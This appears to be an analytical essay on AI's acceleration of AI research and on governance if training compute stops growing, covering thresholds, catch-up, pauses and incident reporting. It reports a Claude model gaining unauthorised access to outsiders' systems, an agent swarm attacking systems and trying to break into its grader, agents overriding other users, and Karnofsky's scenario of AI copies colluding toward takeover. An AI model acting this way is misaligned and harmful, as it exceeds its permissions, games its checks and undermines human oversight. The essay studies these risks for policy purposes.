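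METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but future scores could help. OpenAI's progress settled at its new, faster rate after 2024. If Anthropic's does the same, nostalgebraist's explanation will be more plausible. If Anthropic's keeps accelerating without faster growth in compute, AI's help will be the more likely cause.

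### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

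New algorithms also take both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the amount of experimental compute is given, then

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour)

Doubling the speed therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the current pace may require about ten times the labour. Cotra means the same employees doing everything ten times as fast, not ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

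Kwa's estimate based on the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code is much lower. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them √8, or 2.8, times as productive. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same result, as an early METR trial loosely suggests, they are around twice as productive. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

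Cotra's formula implies that 2.8 times the labour makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast. Cotra's figures also imply that growth in training compute supplied a third to a half of earlier progress. If so, overall progress becomes 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, which is closer to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers than to its 1.9 for Anthropic.

Kwa used data from the spring, and Anthropic has had stronger models since, which explains part of the difference. AI also helps with more than code. But people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial with developers showed, so the reports of a twelvefold gain deserve little weight. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. A fair range for AI's effect on overall progress at Anthropic is 1.3 to 2 times.

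### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

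| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Agent workdays for each human workday | Below 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) |
| Median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |

By August, the tenth of researchers who used AI most were each using over $7,000 of it a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day in November.

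The 3.1 agent workdays measure running time. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that they don't measure discoveries or researchers' productivity. An agent that works for eight hours adds one workday to the total whether it finds a serious bug or produces nothing useful.

Spending overstates the number of AI workers even more. At GPT-5.5's prices, a workday's tokens cost $24 to $240 by the conversion from METR's tasks, so $2,400 would buy the median researcher 10 to 100 AI workers for a day. The true number is lower, because much of the money pays for text that agents read. Even ten AI workers would give each researcher the equivalent of a department if they were as good as human colleagues, but OpenAI's agents still fail to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves.

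Longer tasks need more supervision. Over the six months before September, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Results also depend on the type of work. Agents are far better at watching training runs than at writing code to serve models. Very little of the text that agents produced was planning.

AI agents do help OpenAI's researchers, though. The researchers run more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although they also have more chips. Agents have become so good at fixing technical problems that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, and it expects that work to become the main limit on progress.

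Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes an index in which the company rates each kind of research task by how much of it AI does. At the second-highest level, Claude does most of the task from general instructions while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The figures come from about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from internal records. Claude investigated how people did these tasks and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, so any bias in Claude's view of its own contribution would affect the whole index.

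An earlier test had a more objective measure. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Many copies should excel at this kind of task because a computer can time every attempt, but the result doesn't mean that research as a whole went 52 times as fast.

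### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel argues that much of AI research resembles that test. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He had changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

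Ord objects that models are good at proving things but have shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that models solved a famous problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a list of solved problems has limited value to them, whereas AI companies can use a trick that makes training cheaper or models better even if nobody understands why it works. Persistence and wide reading, two strengths of current models, might therefore be enough for AI research.

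Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. One of its main ingredients, a mechanism called attention, was already known. Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Agents that tried every promising combination of known ideas might have found it that early.

The example is less convincing than it sounds because Patel and Douglas already know which combination worked. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other combinations to try and no theorem prover to reject the bad ones. Checking a formal proof takes almost no computation, but testing whether a new algorithm helps a large model takes much more. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, each in a training run a thousandth the size of its largest. Together, these tests use as much computation as the largest run. If ten ideas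 look promising and the company tests each at a tenth of full size, it uses the same amount again.

Small experiments can also mislead, since some techniques help small models but not large ones. Deciding which results to trust, and which test scores reflect useful ability, takes judgement that models still lack. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic researchers reported "signs of life".

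Patel is probably right about the large part of AI research that consists of improving a known metric, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures support him on that. The figures give less support to his forecast that AI will soon match the best researchers, who also choose which metrics are worth improving.

### Chips for experiments

If labour and experiments matter equally to research, ten times as many AI researchers with the same experimental compute would produce about 3.2 times as much progress, and a hundred times as many would produce ten times as much. Taking chips from experiments to run those researchers would reduce the gain.

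OpenAI evidently has more experiments waiting than chips to run them. In August it moved work on its Astra model to more secure systems for safety reasons, and the chips assigned to certain experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Agents that propose more experiments would therefore mostly lengthen the queue, and would help less than agents that choose better experiments or write code that runs them with less computation.

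*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic removed much of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and the finding concerns a company whose supply of chips is growing quickly.

### Could the process feed on itself?

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo about what they call a software-only singularity. In this scenario the stock of chips stays fixed, but better AI finds better algorithms, which produce still better AI, until years of progress take months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years. Kokotajlo thinks there is over a 50% chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, and that companies are slightly more likely than not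 to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, thinks the evidence is too weak to show that the loop of AI building better AI would keep going for long, though he doesn't deny that AI helps researchers. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear as research speeds up. Neither forecast is about copies of today's models doing all the work, and Kokotajlo's depends on each generation of models building a better one.

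Much of the disagreement is about how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is β in the formula from Whitfill and colleagues. When β is 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the percentage improvement that the same research effort brings in the following year. With experiments held fixed, effective research labour would have to quadruple each time efficiency doubled to keep the pace steady.

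More copies would supply only part of that. If doubling efficiency also halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The other doubling would have to come from each copy doing better research. If β is 0.5, labour only has to double, and the additional copies are just enough. Whether the loop dies out or sustains itself therefore depends on a small difference in β, and nobody has a precise estimate of β for AI research. Erdil's odds seem more reasonable than Kokotajlo's, because compute for experiments is scarce and models are weakest at the judgement that would make each copy more valuable.

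Even without a self-sustaining loop, existing models would help a good deal after a halt. With flat compute and β at 1, algorithms would become about 7 times as efficient over five years at the old speed. If AI's current help makes algorithms improve 1.7 to 3 times as fast, the gain rises to about 12 to 20 times. Gains this large could produce noticeably better models, but would be far smaller than the 525 times that the old trend would have brought.

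### Other sciences

Outside AI and mathematics, running many copies of a model helps most when the answer may already be in existing data. Suppose a company set 1,000 agents to search DNA databases for unknown enzymes, and they found a promising one in 20 hours. Together, the agents would have run for 20,000 hours, or about ten years of eight-hour workdays.

Whether this counted as automated research would depend on who chose which part of the databases to search. If the agents chose it, they would have shown some of the judgement that models lack elsewhere. If people pointed them to the right part, the agents would only have done a large, well-defined search quickly, which many copies can already do well.

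But only the search would be that quick. To learn what an enzyme does, somebody has to make it and test it in a laboratory. Cells take time to grow, and equipment and trained staff are limited. Agents could plan better experiments and analyse the results overnight, but more copies would not make the cells grow faster. Robots could take over some of the handling, though that means building machines rather than copying software.

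New drugs also have to go through clinical trials, the delay that Kapoor and colleagues stress. Suppose a drug takes four years to reach its first trial in people and another seven to finish testing. If AI eliminated the first stage, patients would get the drug after seven years instead of eleven. Choosing better drugs to test could help more than speed. If one drug in ten now succeeds in trials and AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs. Researchers would need years of trial results to find out whether AI had raised the success rate.

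By a rough calculation, existing models could add about 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points a year to US economic growth by speeding up research, or roughly 2% more output after a decade. This assumes that reading, analysis, programming and writing account for a third to a half of the work in an average science, and that the models double the speed of that part, which makes research as a whole 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. It also assumes that research is responsible for half of the 1.5% a year by which US productivity grew in the 2010s. These inputs are guesses, and the benefit would arrive late because new products take years to reach the market. It would also shrink as the easier discoveries ran out, unless the models improved.

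## Safety and governance if capability levels off while use grows

If larger training runs stopped but chip capacity kept growing, the number of AI workers could rise from between 10 million and 100 million at the end of 2026 to a billion within two to four years. This growth would have little effect on which models the main AI laws in Europe and California regulate. Those laws apply to models based on how much computation went into training them, which stays the same however many copies companies run.

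### Thresholds that count only training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. While each generation of models took far more computation to train than the last, a threshold of this kind separated the few most capable models from the rest. Developers also knew before a training run began whether the rules would apply.

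If training runs stopped growing, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. If algorithms became 7 times as efficient over five years of flat compute, a run just under 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes almost 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The extra duties for models above the threshold would not automatically apply to the new model, though the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk.

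Longer reasoning opens another gap. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much training a given amount of extra inference can replace:

effective training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference on a task performs like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute would be under both thresholds, but it would perform like a model well above them. The rule overstates the danger in many cases because, as Ord acknowledges, most ways of using extra inference stop helping at some point. But someone who wanted a dangerous result on a few important tasks could greatly increase inference on those tasks alone.

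Ord finds it awkward to add inference compute to the threshold, because the current rules identify dangerous models, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how each person uses the model. One fix would be a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rule more complicated and leave more borderline cases.

Longer reasoning also means that a company can run fewer copies on the same chips. A regulator who knows only how many chips the company has therefore can't tell whether it is running a million ordinary AI workers or ten thousand that each use 100 times as much computation.

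### Rules for models in use

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful for choosing which models to examine first, but aren't enough to regulate AI on their own. Governments could also regulate deployment by testing each model with the tools and reasoning time that customers will get, and testing it again when either changes a lot. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such tests measure ability directly, so they would still work if training runs stopped growing, and their results would stay valid for longer than they do now.

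Rules can also depend on how much AI is used. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and revenue rises as customers use more AI. But a revenue test misses companies that give their models away and AI companies' use of their own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly addresses this internal use with a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

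Incident reports become more informative as use grows, because rare failures happen often enough to study. SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but they can report only the incidents they detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found nothing else as serious.

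A person who spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years. Incident reporting at this scale therefore depends on AI reviewers, which may overlook the same things as the models they review.

Governments could also keep records of inference capacity by requiring data centres to report how many chips they run and for which large customers. By Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, one H100 chip supports about 15 AI workers, so a million workers need roughly 70,000 chips, which are hard to hide in one place. But Ord points out that inference doesn't need a single large site as training does, so an operator could spread those chips over dozens of ordinary data centres. The records would have to identify customers as well as buildings, and companies would object because competitors could infer how much AI they use.

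### How followers catch up

Many safety policies rely on restricting access to the most capable models, by limiting chip exports or withholding a model from the public. If capability leveled off, these policies would become less effective every year.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will eventually approach the best ones even if the leaders keep spending more. They compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both. Their measure is loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly, and it falls more and more slowly as effective compute C grows:

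loss = minimum + a / C^k

The leader pulls ahead at first, but later it has so little loss left to remove that the other developer catches up. With k at 0.15, hardware power doubling every two years and algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight months, the gap peaks after about three and a half years and has shrunk by more than half after ten. This k is illustrative, but the gap rises and then falls for any positive value.

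A small gap in loss may still matter. A brief on the analysis from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy notes that the leader might keep its advantage in contests against an opponent, where a slightly better player can win most games. The analysis's model may also fail if developers train on material that teaches skills people don't have. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that convergence depends partly on the measure. Scores capped at 100% have to converge eventually, whatever happens to the underlying abilities.

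If the leader stops, the capability level that followers must reach stays fixed. The table shows how long a developer with 1% of the leader's training budget would take to match the model the leader had when the halt began.

| What keeps improving | Years to match the leader's old model |
| --- | --- |
| Chips and algorithms, at the usual pace | 3 |
| Chips, and algorithms at the slower pace of flat compute | 6 to 7 |
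| Chips only | 13 |

These figures assume that followers learn about new algorithms, keep the same budget and are still allowed to train models. They could catch up faster by spending more or by training on the leader's output. If a worldwide ban stopped all training, followers could catch up only by stealing the leader's weights.

The brief concludes that limits on computing hardware may not be enough, and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. It suggests using the period when only large companies have the strongest models to work out safety procedures for everyone else. That period may be short, because Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index within a year of GPT-5's release.

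According to Ord's analysis, if a model needs a lot of inference to do anything impressive, its weights are worth less to a thief or a downloader, who still has to pay for the chips. Running many copies also takes chips, so limits on chips would still restrict how many AI workers a group could run, even after it had a model as good as the best. These limits would do little to stop a small group, though, because 1,000 H100s rented at $2 an hour each cost $48,000 a day and support about 15,000 AI workers.

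### Risks that fall and risks that rise

The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) includes scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up. In the stalled scenario, AI in 2030 quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it still makes mistakes and needs people to guide it. Models already exceed that level on software, where they complete tasks that would take a person about a week half the time. A stall that began in December 2026 would therefore leave more capable systems in use than this scenario describes. The scenarios also differ in what AI can do without varying how many copies are running.

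Risks that depend on new abilities would fall. In October 2026 METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

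If capability stayed level, the reason Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives for calling the risk low would remain valid. The report lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and a halt to larger training runs would remove most of that worry. Models would also stay the same long enough for researchers to understand them.

AI ability could still rise through better algorithms and scaffolds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Limiting only training runs might not stop such models from improving their successors.

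Anthropic's case also rests partly on its judgment that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe in customers' hands than inside the company. A halt would change that comparison, because customers' use would grow most.

Misuse grows with use even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. If a filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests, a million attempts produce 1,000 successes and ten million produce 10,000. People who run a downloaded model can remove its filter. But defenders benefit when capability levels off, because they can use the best models to fix weaknesses before most attackers have equally good ones. This helps with software, which a company can update overnight, but much less with biological threats.

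Agents that work for different people can fail in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

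No single remedy worked for every task. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while blocking agents from placing food orders until they had read their messages helped with ordering. A regulator or an industry body could turn such findings into standards for how agents deal with one another. But the experiments used everyday tasks and simulated people, so they don't show how much damage the same faults would do in a supply chain, for example. Ten times as many agents would also form about a hundred times as many possible pairs.

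*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that agents will trade and coordinate faster than people can supervise, in markets closely connected to the ordinary economy. It warns that a failure among agents could then spread to everyone else, and suggests designing these markets deliberately instead of letting them grow by accident. One option is to make the boundary with the human economy less permeable, so that agents' losses don't spread across it.

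Firms would depend more on AI as they reorganised around a few models and stopped hiring people who could do the work without them. A fault in one widely used model would then affect thousands of firms at once. Having a single agent serve everybody, which worked best in *Worse Together*, would make this problem worse.

Job losses would also depend more on how widely AI is used than on new abilities. If existing models saved 5% to 15% of US working hours and nobody found other uses for the time, the lost work would equal about 8 to 25 million full-time jobs. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 0.4 to 2.5 million a year. In practice people would find other uses for much of the time, but the new work would not always go to the same people or places. Axios reported that Amodei's proposals in June included wage insurance and a larger safety net. Governments could start on these before knowing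 whether better models are coming.

### Danger through numbers alone

In the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower people without being smarter than them. A company that had trained the first human-level system could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with people's, they could work together in secret, gain money and human helpers, and build up computing power out of people's reach.

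Karnofsky's figure of about 300 million AI copies running for a year follows if training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. For current models, the computation used in a 10²⁷ FLOP training run could run only about 2 million AI workers for a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per workday. The world's chips could run 10 to 100 million. If that capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, as it has recently, it would reach 300 million in one to three years, so a halt to larger training runs would not prevent AI from reaching Karnofsky's figure.

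Current models do not meet the argument's other conditions. Karnofsky assumed copies that could do whatever people can do, but OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they are given. Current models also lack the reliability over long tasks and the ability to learn on the job that a secret plan lasting months would require. The copies run for many customers and companies, and most cannot contact one another.

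Copies of today's AI can still cooperate in harmful ways on a small scale. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that a swarm with similar goals but greater ability could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

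That prediction depends on better models. More copies of the same ones would mainly make such incidents more frequent. Suppose each AI worker has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of causing a serious incident. On average, ten million workers would cause one every 100 days, and a billion would cause one every day. Society can probably recover from frequent incidents of limited size, as it does from car crashes and fraud. The risk would be greater if copies of one model all failed at once in response to the same trigger.

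Karnofsky's argument is therefore weak for today's models as they are. It would be much stronger if a new method let them learn on the job, because the copies would already be running when they gained that ability.

### Stopping or slowing on purpose

Some proposals from late 2026 would deliberately bring about part of a halt. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made the most far-reaching one in an interview, speaking as a private citizen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He calls on AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer 10% than 1%. METR's low rating doesn't contradict this, since it covers models that existed in July and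 Christiano is talking about their successors.

He argues for pausing now because a later pause might fail. If a company built a dangerously powerful system and held it back, someone, possibly China, could steal it or the methods behind it. The company would then find it very hard to slow down, even if its own models were going wrong.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His plan would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then set common limits among companies in democracies, and eventually seek agreement with countries such as China. He also proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

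| Measure | What stops or waits | What companies can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano's pause | New algorithms, until security is good enough | Run existing models and add chips |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model's work on its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Train models and use new ones for other work |
| Anthropic's own steps | The same work for 14 days, the next large training run until at least January, and general release of new frontier models | Sell the models it has already released |

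The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's steps and notes that its 14-day period is far shorter than Amodei recommended. For a company that builds a new model every three months, 14 days would lengthen each cycle by at most 16%, while 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67% to 100%. The actual delay would be smaller because older models could keep helping in the meantime. Anthropic says it may extend the period, and that it used the delay in training to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

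A literal pause on algorithms would be almost the reverse of a scaling halt, since companies could still do larger training runs with existing methods. Growth in training compute supplied perhaps a third to a half of past progress, so models might keep improving at a third to a half of the old pace. A cap on the size of training runs would still allow progress from new algorithms. Only both together would hold capability roughly level, and verifying that nobody is developing new algorithms is much harder than counting chips.

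Critics of Amodei's plan mostly doubt that companies should be in charge of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks the safety standard Anthropic sets for others to copy is far too low. Amodei concedes that staying ahead to set an example also speeds up the field.

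*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses another list of complaints, which includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answers that the deals are ordinary business and predate his call for pacing. They are consistent with slowing down if the chips mostly run existing models for customers. But the same chips can train new models, so outsiders need to see how the company divides them between the two uses.

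They also need a way to tell whether progress has slowed. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators may have little to verify. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Perplexity is easy to compare over time, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, better scaffolds and longer reasoning, the gains most likely to continue during a halt.

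None of the measures in the table limits how many copies of a released model companies run or how many chips they buy, so the end of a pause would be more dangerous than its beginning. If inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year during a two-year pause, almost 12 times as many chips would be available to run the first new model afterwards. Ord considers the number of copies that can run on a new model's first day a key quantity for governance, because it determines how suddenly the world changes. Regulators could reduce the shock by limiting the share of existing chips that a new model may use in its first months.
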